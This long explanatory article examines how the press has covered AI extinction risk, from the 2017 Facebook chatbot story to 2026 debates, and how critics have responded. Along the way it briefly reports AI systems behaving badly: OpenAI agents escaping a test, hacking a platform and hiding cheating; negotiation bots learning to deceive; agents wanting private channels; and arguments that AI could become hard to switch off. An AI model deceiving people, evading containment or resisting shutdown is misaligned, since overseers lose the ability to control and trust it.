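# Press coverage of AI extinction risk and its critics

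## What do critics of the coverage object to?

Since 2023, newspapers, broadcasters and news sites have often carried warnings that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone. The warnings come from scientists, campaigners and the companies that build the technology. They concern existential risk from AI, the chance that it ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. The coverage has drawn steady criticism. Some critics say that reporters pass the warnings on without checking them, or that the topic draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Others say that newsrooms spent years ignoring a serious danger.

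### The extinction claim and the people who make it

The argument for extinction risk starts from systems more capable than people, which many technology firms hope to build. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* gives two ideas that explain why such a system could be a threat. The first is misalignment, which means that the system's goals differ from ours. The second is instrumental convergence, which means that a system with almost any goal would gather resources and remove obstacles, and humans could be both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has imagined a machine whose only goal is to make diamonds, and which uses the atoms in human bodies as raw material. The machine need not hate anyone or be conscious.

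The last step is loss of control, in which AI improves AI faster than people can understand or contain, and its makers can no longer control it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls this the nightmare scenario. News stories often mix it with another danger, that people will use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, which could happen even if AI stayed under human control.

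Experts disagree about the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has put it at 10–20%, while Yann LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks it negligible. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, researchers at McGill University, Google and the Université de Montréal, argues that a focus on extinction may keep society from dealing with AI's disruptive effects now. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a veteran of the computer industry disputes the argument for extinction risk step by step, saying that intelligence has no single scale, that self-improvement levels off as other real processes do, and that machines do not develop goals of their own. The claim about self-improvement is the hardest to judge. Axios reported that AI's ability to speed up AI research, the process in question,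 had leapt within a year, but that does not show that the process has no limit.

Two sceptical articles summarise the same study differently. In 2025 researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. Michael Hiltzik, in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), took the study to mean that the researchers could not rule out such threats but thought they probably should be ruled out. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports that RAND found extinction through changes to the climate plausible, since AI might produce very potent greenhouse gases unnoticed.

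A risk advocate, in the sense used from here on, is a person or group that publicly argues that AI could cause human extinction and that action is needed. Critics often say "doomer". The press quotes several kinds:

- Academics, such as Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.
- Campaigners, such as Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, or Andrea Miotti, whose group ControlAI seeks public attention partly through online video. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an episode of the YouTube programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million views.
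- Laboratory staff, such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there and backed him.
- Chief executives, among them Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

These people want different things. Miotti has called for an international treaty to ban superintelligence, a term for AI far beyond human ability, while Amodei runs a company that builds some of the most advanced AI. An argument about a chief executive's motives therefore may not apply to a professor or a campaigner who has no product to sell.

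Advocates' estimates also differ in meaning. Advocates use the term p(doom) for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for the death of all humans within a decade, while Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which may fall short of extinction. A story that lists the two figures side by side is comparing estimates of different outcomes.

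### Three groups of critics, and a complaint from the other side

The best-known critics care most about harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, misinformation, lost work and pollution. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, has made this case since at least 2023. Columbia Journalism Review's *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023) reported that when industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement on extinction that year, she compared them to people shouting about a monster to draw attention away from their own practices. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she argued that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia tell the same story, in which all-powerful machines are inevitable, and that the media leave readers to decide only whether those machines are good or bad.

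The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, shares much of this view but accepts that many advocates are sincere. He wants urgent legislation on fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, is concerned with power. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball quotes his warning that rules built around "a future fantasy" neglect the work of governing existing technology. Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist and lead author of a paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, considers who is speaking. She observes in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that few people in the technology industry need to fear that a biased algorithm will deny them a job or a bank loan.

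Other critics like the technology and think fear will hold it back. The Persuasion essay warns that limits on AI could block the tools people need against pandemics or asteroid strikes. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* says news coverage feeds a panic in which scare tactics crowd out reasoned debate. Some of these critics, like the chief executives, have money at stake. New Humanist notes that the investor Peter Thiel, an early opponent of fear-driven regulation, holds stakes in several AI companies.

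The third group studies communication. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has analysed public talk about technology for two decades, works on technology panics, which are waves of alarm about a new technology that go beyond the evidence. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she begins her explanation with commercial incentives, citing a Guardian writer who said that his piece on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its best-case counterpart. Weiss-Blatt is hardly neutral, since the same essay contrasts optimists who build with "doomsayers" who try to stop them. Rasmus Nielsen was director of the Reuters Institute in Oxford when he wrote *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He agrees with her that reporters often take claims at face value, but he points mainly to the industry's promises.

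The critics disagree about how talk of extinction affects regulation. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that companies use it to hold off rules on present harms. Kayser-Bril notes that the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning in September 2023 and within months pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. Weiss-Blatt associates the same talk with a rush of strict bills, noting that they followed the alarming headlines. Both arguments rely on the order of events, which doesn't establish a cause. Extinction talk could also have weakened one law while prompting another.

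Several journalists think the press has instead taken the issue too lightly. At the end of 2024, Shakeel Hashim's *The media reckons with AGI* urged newsrooms to stop treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, as a fringe concern. Columbia Journalism Review has described similar appeals by Kevin Roose of the New York Times, the technology writer Casey Newton and Joshua Rothman of the New Yorker. By September 2026 the complaint had grown sharper. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* accused many progressive critics of dismissing documented hacking by AI systems as marketing. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* is largely dismissive of extinction probabilities but also faults critics who reject the warnings by reflex.

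### Five charges

Critics tend to deliver their objections all at once. They contain five separate charges, and evidence could bear out one while undermining another.

One objection is to the volume of coverage. In September 2026, Hiltzik wrote that there was "scarcely a single news website or cable show" that had not run with the story. Researchers can partly check this objection by measuring extinction's share of AI coverage, but someone still has to judge what share the topic deserves.

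Poor testing of claims is a separate fault, because an outlet could write about extinction every day and still question each source hard. Ball complains that no one seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his 10%. Stories that test such claims would include questions about method and give outside experts room to answer. Critics can also fail to test claims. The journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, attacks the press for spreading Coxon's claims without evidence, and describes them as claims that software has become sentient. The passages of Coxon's posts that Axios and The Nation quote are about self-improving superintelligence and do not mention sentience.

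Critics also object that coverage of extinction risk distracts from other issues. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that existential risk gives executives a convenient way to avoid known harms, just as opposition to data centres and classroom AI is growing. That argument concerns executives' motives. To support the distraction hypothesis, that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms, a researcher would have to show that present harms received less attention than they otherwise would have. The critics also disagree about what the public is missing. Lennard points to data centres and military AI, Jecker includes medical benefits among the neglected topics, and the Breakthrough Journal article focuses on people misusing AI in ways that could kill millions without causing human extinction.

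Some critics see hidden interests behind the coverage, those of companies or of donors. The communication professor Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still advertise the power of the product. The Nation replies that nobody has explained how an employee who attacks his company as he leaves is doing its marketing. This only partly answers Serazio, who says the sales effect may be unintended, but an unintended effect is not evidence of a scheme. Weiss-Blatt, who is concerned with donors, says that reports rarely mention the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who have paid for much of the work on existential risk, or the movements they support. Readers can test her claim by checking what stories disclose about the people they quote.

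The fifth charge is that the coverage harms public understanding and, as a result, the field. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull The Plug, says that journalists "parrot the round numbers" until citizens no longer know what to believe. The Irish Times columnist Hugh Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, says more mildly that the coverage leaves people "uncomfortably short on answers". The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026), goes further, saying that constant attention to end-of-the-world scenarios "has made the situation worse". If Jones is right that repeated alarms breed disbelief, AI safety research could suffer. This is the technical and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, and it includes work unrelated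 to extinction. Polls and experiments can test whether readers do become confused or cynical, but Jones cites none.

### Framing, agenda-setting and false balance

One idea from the study of journalism that recurs in these disputes is framing, the choice of what a story is about, which suggests to readers how to understand it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many outlets framed this as a story about dangerous machines, reporting that the agents had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards and left a route to the internet open, which shifts the focus to the company's carelessness. The facts allow both framings, since the agents, according to an account in the Breakthrough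 Journal, broke instructions and covered up cheating inside a badly secured test.

Agenda-setting is the effect of the amount of coverage on which issues people think matter. It can work even on readers who reject every claim in the stories. *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, a column in ITWeb, argues that whoever influences which risks receive attention can shape regulation without writing the rules. John Mecklin, who edits the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, defends his magazine's choice to cover existential threats first. If one of them comes true, he argues, no civilisation will remain to deal with other problems. That reasoning gives weight even to an unlikely catastrophe, but critics answer that someone must first show the catastrophe is plausible.

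Platforming someone means giving their claims prominence through interviews, opinion space or headlines. It differs from endorsement, since an interviewer can give an advocate airtime and spend most of it on hard questions. In Prospect, Bender complains that newsrooms are too quick to believe industry insiders, while they either ignore critics or confine them to a "sceptics box".

False balance means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence or expertise behind them is unequal. Climate reporting is the familiar example. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that human-made climate change was real and imminent. Hashim writes that for decades afterwards, journalists practised "both-sidesism" instead of taking the scientific consensus seriously. Readers who saw one climate scientist and one contrarian in each story could easily conclude that experts were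 evenly split.

Hashim concludes that the press should not repeat the mistake with AI. Bode instead treats climate change as a well-evidenced harm that already kills people, and argues that the AI warnings look baseless by comparison. He thinks the press distorts the picture by giving a speculative danger the prominence that a measured one deserves. The Breakthrough Journal authors have spent much of their careers disputing environmental forecasts of catastrophe, and they conclude from that experience that someone should examine each step on the path to disaster. A columnist in The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* treats AI doom as the successor to "climate alarmism".

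All of these critics can cite the climate precedent because balance is false only when the two sides are unequal, and they disagree about whether that is true here. Climate scientists had measurements and a broad consensus. Researchers have no comparable consensus on AI extinction, and the parties also dispute whose opinion should count. Surveys of AI researchers record what people who know the technology think. Talking Points Memo, following Marcus, objects that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect the catastrophe to come from. Bender wants "many different kinds of expertise" in the debate, and Jecker says that technology workers lack training in ethics. A newsroom that consults only AI researchers may therefore reach a different idea of fair balance from one that also calls biologists, security analysts and ethicists.

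## How did the press cover dangerous AI before ChatGPT?

When OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, reporters had been writing about dangerous machines for decades and had well-known fiction to draw on. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921, introduced the word "robot" and depicted artificial workers killing almost every human. In the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, a computer network named Skynet becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity.

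For a long time, news coverage of AI looked little like today's coverage of extinction risk. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examined three decades of AI coverage in the New York Times. In the late 1980s, the Times linked AI with speech and space weapons, and concern about the field's lack of progress peaked in 1988. Fear of losing control of AI grew later. In 2009, the Times ran a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where computer scientists debated whether to limit research that might lead to machines escaping human control. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, co-chaired the panel behind that meeting.

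### The wave of 2014 to 2016

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that misaligned AI could destroy humanity. That October, Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Neither Musk nor Hawking was an AI researcher, but reporters soon used their names as shorthand for this worry. A 2015 New York Times article, which Fast and Horvitz quote, set out to explain what troubled "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking". Other reports dealt with more immediate dangers. A 2014 Times article listed lost jobs, robotic warfare and surveillance.

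Coverage was also growing. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, reviewed earlier research and found that several studies date a steep rise in AI reporting to 2014–2016. Fast and Horvitz found that the rise in the New York Times began in late 2009, so Musk and Hawking can't have started it there.

AI researchers complained about both the text and the pictures in press coverage. Newspapers often illustrated articles on AI with stills from the *Terminator* films, and Nielsen reports that computer scientists still complain in private about the press's obsession with "killer robots". The pictures also misrepresented warnings like Bostrom's, which did not depend on hostile robots.

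### The Facebook chatbots

The best-known press error of the period began with an experiment on negotiation. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), who worked at Facebook and Georgia Tech, gave two programs a small pile of books, hats and balls to divide between them. Each program had its own private values for the items, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a program to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, but it compromised too readily. They then used reinforcement learning, having it practise against another program and rewarding it for good deals.

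When both programs kept learning in this way, their messages drifted from normal English because the reward depended only on the deal, not on whether people could follow the language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that a program might repeat "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. The team wanted programs that could talk to people, so it stopped one from learning further and regularly retrained the other on human dialogue.

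This was a minor technical point in the paper. Lewis and colleagues put more emphasis on another result, that the programs had learnt to deceive. A program would feign interest in an item it did not value so that it could "concede" it later. The headlines were about the language, though people worried about AI might have found the deception more interesting.

Facebook announced the work on 14 June 2017, in a post saying the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". Early reports were calm. The Poetry Foundation (2017), for example, repeated the Atlantic's account that the researchers simply had to "tweak their model". On 14 July the website Co.Design asked in a headline whether we should stop AI from inventing languages. Its article correctly explained that Facebook had chosen to make the bots use plain English, but it also printed some of their garbled messages, which other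 sites copied. Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* quoted a blunter line, "Then they stopped it", about the researchers.

The story spread soon after a public quarrel between Musk and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. On 15 July Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilisation. Zuckerberg called such doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible", and Musk answered that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* (Sneha, 2017), written for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, traced the coverage that followed. On 29 July the website Inquisitr published the garbled messages alongside a comparison to Skynet. Tech Times cited Inquisitr, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took the story from IANS. IANS also wrongly dated the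 incident to just after the quarrel, which made it look like timely support for Musk. One version, Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand*, said that "things got out of hand".

By 1 August the story had reached the British national press, where the Telegraph ran the headline "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". Quartz counted dozens of misleading articles, including one that said engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) noted that the Sun had asked whether machines were taking over, while Australia's Seven News declared an "artificial intelligence emergency". Coverage that quoted experts could also be alarmist. Gizmodo found a British tabloid quoting a robotics professor who said that similar technology "could be lethal" in military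 robots.

Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, told Snopes that there had been no panic. He said the team had stopped some experiments and changed the reward, and that if this counted as shutting down AI, then every researcher did so whenever they stopped a job on a machine. The headlines had a small basis in fact, but reporters had invented the fear and the end of the project, which continued.

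Some corrections went too far in the other direction. The Register said the bots were hardly speaking a language, although Lewis described what they used as a simple language. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) praised the BBC for checking the facts, then ended with the unrelated good news that AI was removing extremist videos from YouTube.

Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) found the story still circulating on social media four years later, despite the corrections, often with pictures of scary robots. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) brought it up again in covering a social network for AI agents. Some agents there had posted about wanting private channels, and Batra suspected that the 2017 coverage was in the text they had learnt from. Kahn dismissed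 the posts as mimicry but thought that future agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning might well develop codes that people struggle to monitor. The Facebook experiment was no emergency, but it was reasonable to ask whether AI agents could develop such codes.

### Lipton's "misinformation epidemic"

A few months earlier, Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher then finishing his doctorate, had accused the press of much wider failings. *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, a post on his blog Approximately Correct, argued that public interest in AI had outgrown public understanding, and that "charlatans" had filled the gap. He had seen the incentive himself when he wrote for a data-science website, where articles on deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, drew roughly ten times as many readers as articles on other topics.

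Lipton blamed self-appointed "influencers" and futurists as well as journalists. He accused reporters of confusing real technology with fiction, exaggerating how closely neural networks resemble brains, and offering expert opinions without expertise. His main example was a Vanity Fair article about Musk and an AI apocalypse, which he called a masterclass in "low-quality, opportunistic journalism".

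In the comments under Lipton's post, one reader argued that journalists usually did distinguish existing narrow systems from AGI, and that AGI would be an existential threat. Lipton answered that bad coverage far outweighed good, though he named a few writers he admired. Asked what harm bad coverage did, he said that people worried about sentient machines while overlooking biased algorithms, lost jobs and recommendation systems designed to maximize clicks. This is the distraction hypothesis, and he stated it well before the 2023 extinction statement. Another reader objected that critics lump Yudkowsky's arguments together with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions of a "Singularity", a moment when technology transforms human life beyond recognition. The objection has some merit, since Lipton called the Singularity "quasi-religious" and did not address an argument like Bostrom's.

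The Guardian brought the charge to a much larger audience in 2018 by quoting Lipton's description of AI coverage as "sensationalised crap". His claim that most coverage was rubbish was an impression, based on examples and personal experience rather than a count of articles. He also blamed corporate laboratories. During the Facebook affair he told The Register that they promoted their breakthroughs too aggressively, in articles that looked like journalism but made little effort to be objective. Facebook's post about the chatbots is a fair example, since it said the bots could "think intelligently about what to say". In September 2018, according to MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is often overhyped—and here’s why that’s dangerous* (2018), Lipton warned a conference about opportunists who made overblown claims for AI. He objected to exaggeration that sold people something as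 well as exaggeration that frightened them.

### What the studies found

Fast and Horvitz found that optimistic New York Times articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one between January 1986 and mid-2016. From more than three million articles published in that period, they extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three online workers to read each paragraph, rate its attitude to AI's future from pessimistic to optimistic, and mark any hopes and fears it expressed from a list of specific ones.

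Fear of losing control of AI more than tripled as a share of AI articles from its level in the 1980s. It was still rare, with only 231 mentions in thirty years, and that figure is probably too high because a paragraph counted even if only one worker marked it as expressing the fear. When the researchers checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it.

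In *An Industry-Led Debate* (Reuters Institute, December 2018), Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of AI coverage by six British outlets. Wolfson College's *Making Robots Public* (2019) lists them as the Telegraph, the Mail, the Guardian, HuffPost, the BBC and the British edition of Wired. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Journalists presented AI as the answer to all sorts of problems, including the slow delivery of coffee (*UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry*), and rarely asked whether it was the best answer. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning outlets emphasised ethics and discrimination.

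Musk appeared in 12% of the British articles, according to New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*. That is a large share for one person, but it isn't a count of his warnings about AI. It includes every mention of him, and some may have been about the driving software his car company promoted.

In 2020, Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal tested the researchers' grievance. They coined the term "Terminator Syndrome" for the belief that negative coverage, especially *Terminator* imagery, was to blame for public worry about AI. They ran news data from 1956 to 2018 through a Google program that scores the emotional tone of text, and found no support for the claim that coverage was negative. The method is a weak point because, as Ryazanov and colleagues object, such programs are black boxes whose scores are hard to interpret. Fast and Horvitz had already warned that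 emotional tone differs from optimism about AI. For example, a cheerful article can describe a frightening prospect. Still, the result agrees with what human readers found in the New York Times.

Most other research from before ChatGPT reached similar conclusions, though Ryazanov and colleagues mention exceptions and say that coverage became slightly more negative over time.

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020, from fields including computing, literature and social science, about which stories about AI they thought dominated. The scholars said public conversation treated AI as either a threat or a miracle cure. They cited *The Terminator* more than any other film, followed by *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a ship's computer turns on its crew. One scientist called the idea that AI threatens jobs or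 humanity "absolute nonsense". The interviewees felt there was a lack of stories about ordinary uses of AI and about what people might want from it.

The interviews are evidence of what experts believed. Chubb and colleagues say they did not measure the stories in circulation. Their questions also covered films and corporate marketing, so a scholar who named *The Terminator* may not have been describing the news.

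### Why researchers saw killer robots everywhere

The counts and the complaints can both be right, partly because AI coverage grew while fear of losing control took up a larger, though still small, share of it. A researcher in 2016 would have seen many more stories about losing control of AI than in 1990, even if upbeat stories still outnumbered them.

The samples also missed some of the coverage that annoyed researchers. Several of the largest studies relied mainly on the New York Times, while the Facebook story spread through tabloids and websites that rewrote one another's copy. Fast and Horvitz analysed only the text of articles, so a hopeful article about medical software would have counted as optimistic even if an editor had illustrated it with a picture of the Terminator.

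Few researchers had much say in the coverage. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) examined which AI scholars American and British news media cited. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, it found that the top ten received 70% of the attention. Other researchers mostly encountered the coverage as readers or through other people's questions. Lipton wrote that when he told educated people what he did for a living, they regularly asked him about the Singularity. Product announcements, however common in newspapers, are unlikely to prompt such questions.

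Above all, the studies and the researchers were judging different things, since an article can be positive and still be wrong. The Reuters Institute team concluded that British coverage led readers to expect something close to a general intelligence, a set of technologies "capable of solving nearly any problem". A reader who believes this already credits AI with much of the power it has in the killer-robot stories.

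## How did extinction become mainstream news between 2023 and mid-2026?

In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, Kevin Roose of the New York Times published a long conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which tried to break up his marriage. Microsoft's chief technology officer later called it one of the most-read stories in the paper's history, according to Freethink. Also in February 2023, Time magazine put the race between AI companies on its cover. In an email promoting the issue, Time (2023) told subscribers that "this time is different" and that they should be at least as concerned as excited.

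AI extinction risk reached the front pages over the next four months, mostly through opinion essays and open letters rather than original reporting.

### Two essays and a letter

On 24 March the New York Times ran an opinion essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a group best known for criticising social media. They compared AI to an aircraft whose engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing. They wrote that people had "summoned an alien intelligence", which could "rapidly eat the whole human culture". That afternoon Mollman (2023), in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*, reported Harari's warning for Fortune as news, although the only new event was the essay's publication.

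Six months later the Times printed an opposing essay, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reposted on his site, Schneier on Security (2023). The essay linked some "doomsayers" to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and called their hype "a misguided bet with our future".

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, reached the press on 29 March. The signatories asked laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. If that could not happen quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and also raised propaganda and lost jobs, but the body of the letter does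 not use the word "extinction".

Some outlets did little more than reproduce or quote the letter. Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023) was the letter itself, printed beneath a description of the institute. Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023) was a list of quotations.

Time did more reporting. In *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, Perrigo (2023) reported that Sam Altman's name had appeared among the signatories and then disappeared, and that the magazine could not verify every signature. He quoted two signatories, Gary Marcus and Simeon Campos, who runs an AI safety start-up, but nobody who disagreed with them. He also wrote in his own voice that many experts feared humanity was "sleepwalking into catastrophe".

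Within two days, the press was also covering the letter's critics. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts had expressed concern after the letter cited their work. One was Margaret Mitchell, a former head of ethical AI research at Google. In PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, she says that the letter treats "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and sets priorities that suit the institute's supporters.

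The first work cited in the letter's footnotes is a paper on the biases and environmental impact of language models, which Mitchell wrote with Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and a fourth researcher. In eNCA's *Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics*, Gebru objected that the paper warns against inflated claims like those in the letter. In Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, she and her co-authors accepted some of the letter's recommendations, such as ways to distinguish synthetic media from real media, but accused the signatories of "fearmongering".

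The press therefore reported the critics' side promptly and under blunt headlines, but often in a separate story. Someone who read only Perrigo's story would have found no objection to the letter.

Reporters also tended to treat everyone who signed as a believer in doom. WIRED later covered a study of the signatories' reasons and reported that many were not worried about extinction at all. Nirit Weiss-Blatt told WIRED that professors with other concerns had "lent their name and credibility" to advocates of a more extreme view, a comment she reproduces on her page *Publications*.

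Eliezer Yudkowsky had not signed the pause letter because he thought six months was far too short. Time published his opinion essay on 29 March, the day of Perrigo's report. He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted governments to halt large training runs worldwide and to enforce the halt, if necessary, by destroying a "rogue datacenter" in an airstrike. The pause letter was far less certain of disaster and did not call for force.

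Yudkowsky's essay spread much as Harari's had. Business Insider ran a news story about it, and a reporter raised it at a White House briefing. A columnist in BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) quoted it at length and assured readers that he was "not some random Cassandra".

Skeptic magazine published a reply, and the magazine's founder, Michael Shermer, told Yudkowsky directly that people were far more likely to die from a lightning strike or a collision with a deer than from AI. But counts of past deaths provide very little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that could happen only once.

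### From Hinton's resignation to "The End of Humanity"

On 1 May the New York Times reported, from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, that he was leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. The article noted that many other experts, including some of his students and colleagues, considered the threat hypothetical. Unlike an essay, his resignation was an event, so editors could think it worth reporting even if they didn't share his fears.

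Four weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, issued the extinction statement. In 22 words, the signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times that the statement was short because a long list of remedies "dilutes the message". According to Columbia Journalism Review, it was also short because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it.

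The text was so short that reporters had almost nothing to test. It gave no mechanism, probability or policy, so the news was who had signed it, including Hinton, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The New York Times did mention sceptics who thought the technology was too immature to pose such a threat.

A fuller answer appeared the next day on the website of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) grants that recent progress may have raised the chance of an AI wiping out humanity, but argues that a "rogue human" using AI could probably do any harm a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. It concludes that other AI risks are as important and more urgent. Within weeks, an editorial in the journal *Nature* also called for less talk of doomsday.

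Time followed at once with an issue dated 12 June. Its cover read "The End of Humanity", with the letters A and I glowing inside the last word, and "How Real is the Risk?" in smaller type beneath. The magazine's main answer was an opinion essay by Hendrycks himself, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023). He imagined a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails, then run the inbox, then spend money. Rivals that give their systems less autonomy fall behind, and eventually the executive's own role is nominal.

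From there he argued that natural selection works wherever individuals differ, pass on their traits and succeed at different rates, and that competing AI systems would soon meet these conditions. Selection would favour selfish systems that were hard to switch off, and people would hand over more and more control to AI because their competitors were doing so.

That argument is about humans losing their place as the dominant species, and Time titled it *Survival of the Fittest* in print. It doesn't describe how everyone would die. Its claim is more careful and less final than the cover line.

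They may also have missed that Hendrycks's own centre had organised the extinction statement he was discussing. The byline named him as director of the Center for AI Safety, but the essay attributed the statement to "a broad coalition of AI experts" without mentioning the centre's role.

Other contributors wrote about different problems. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in Time that companies and countries might do best by moving slowly, since a reckless race could doom them all. The political scientist Ian Bremmer began his list of the biggest dangers with disinformation and surveillance (Bremmer (2023), in *The AI détente*). Neither essay was a sceptic's reply to Hendrycks.

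Coverage of the backlash to the cover was thin. TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring ‘End of Humanity’ Slammed as Fake News* based its headline on posts by anonymous Twitter users, one of whom called the cover "not only widely inaccurate but dangerous". It quoted no expert on either side. Time, which had a circulation of about 1.35 million, did not answer TheWrap's request for comment.

All this was disorienting for people who had worried about AI for years. In *Why Worry?*, Asterisk's editors recall that when they began planning an issue about AI risk in January 2023, they expected to have to persuade people to take it seriously. A few months later, the New Yorker and the Financial Times had run essays on the subject, Time had put it on its cover, the British prime minister was paying attention, and the editors wrote that "our moms are scared."

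### The first sustained criticism

Weiss-Blatt had objected before most of this happened. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published in April 2023, she complained that scaremongering had spread from British tabloids, with headlines such as "Attack of the psycho chatbot", to prestigious outlets. Her examples from those outlets were the Harari and Yudkowsky essays, both opinion pieces, and she did not discuss whether an outlet promotes a view by printing it as opinion. Still, Time made an editorial choice when it picked one advocate in March and another for its cover in June, which supports her complaint in that respect.

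She accused Altman of "AI panic marketing". She showed that he had talked about frightening AI for years, quoting a 2016 interview in which he described stocking guns, gold and gas masks for a catastrophe. She inferred that he talked this way to sell OpenAI's products, and supported this by citing a Los Angeles Times columnist who had drawn the same inference.

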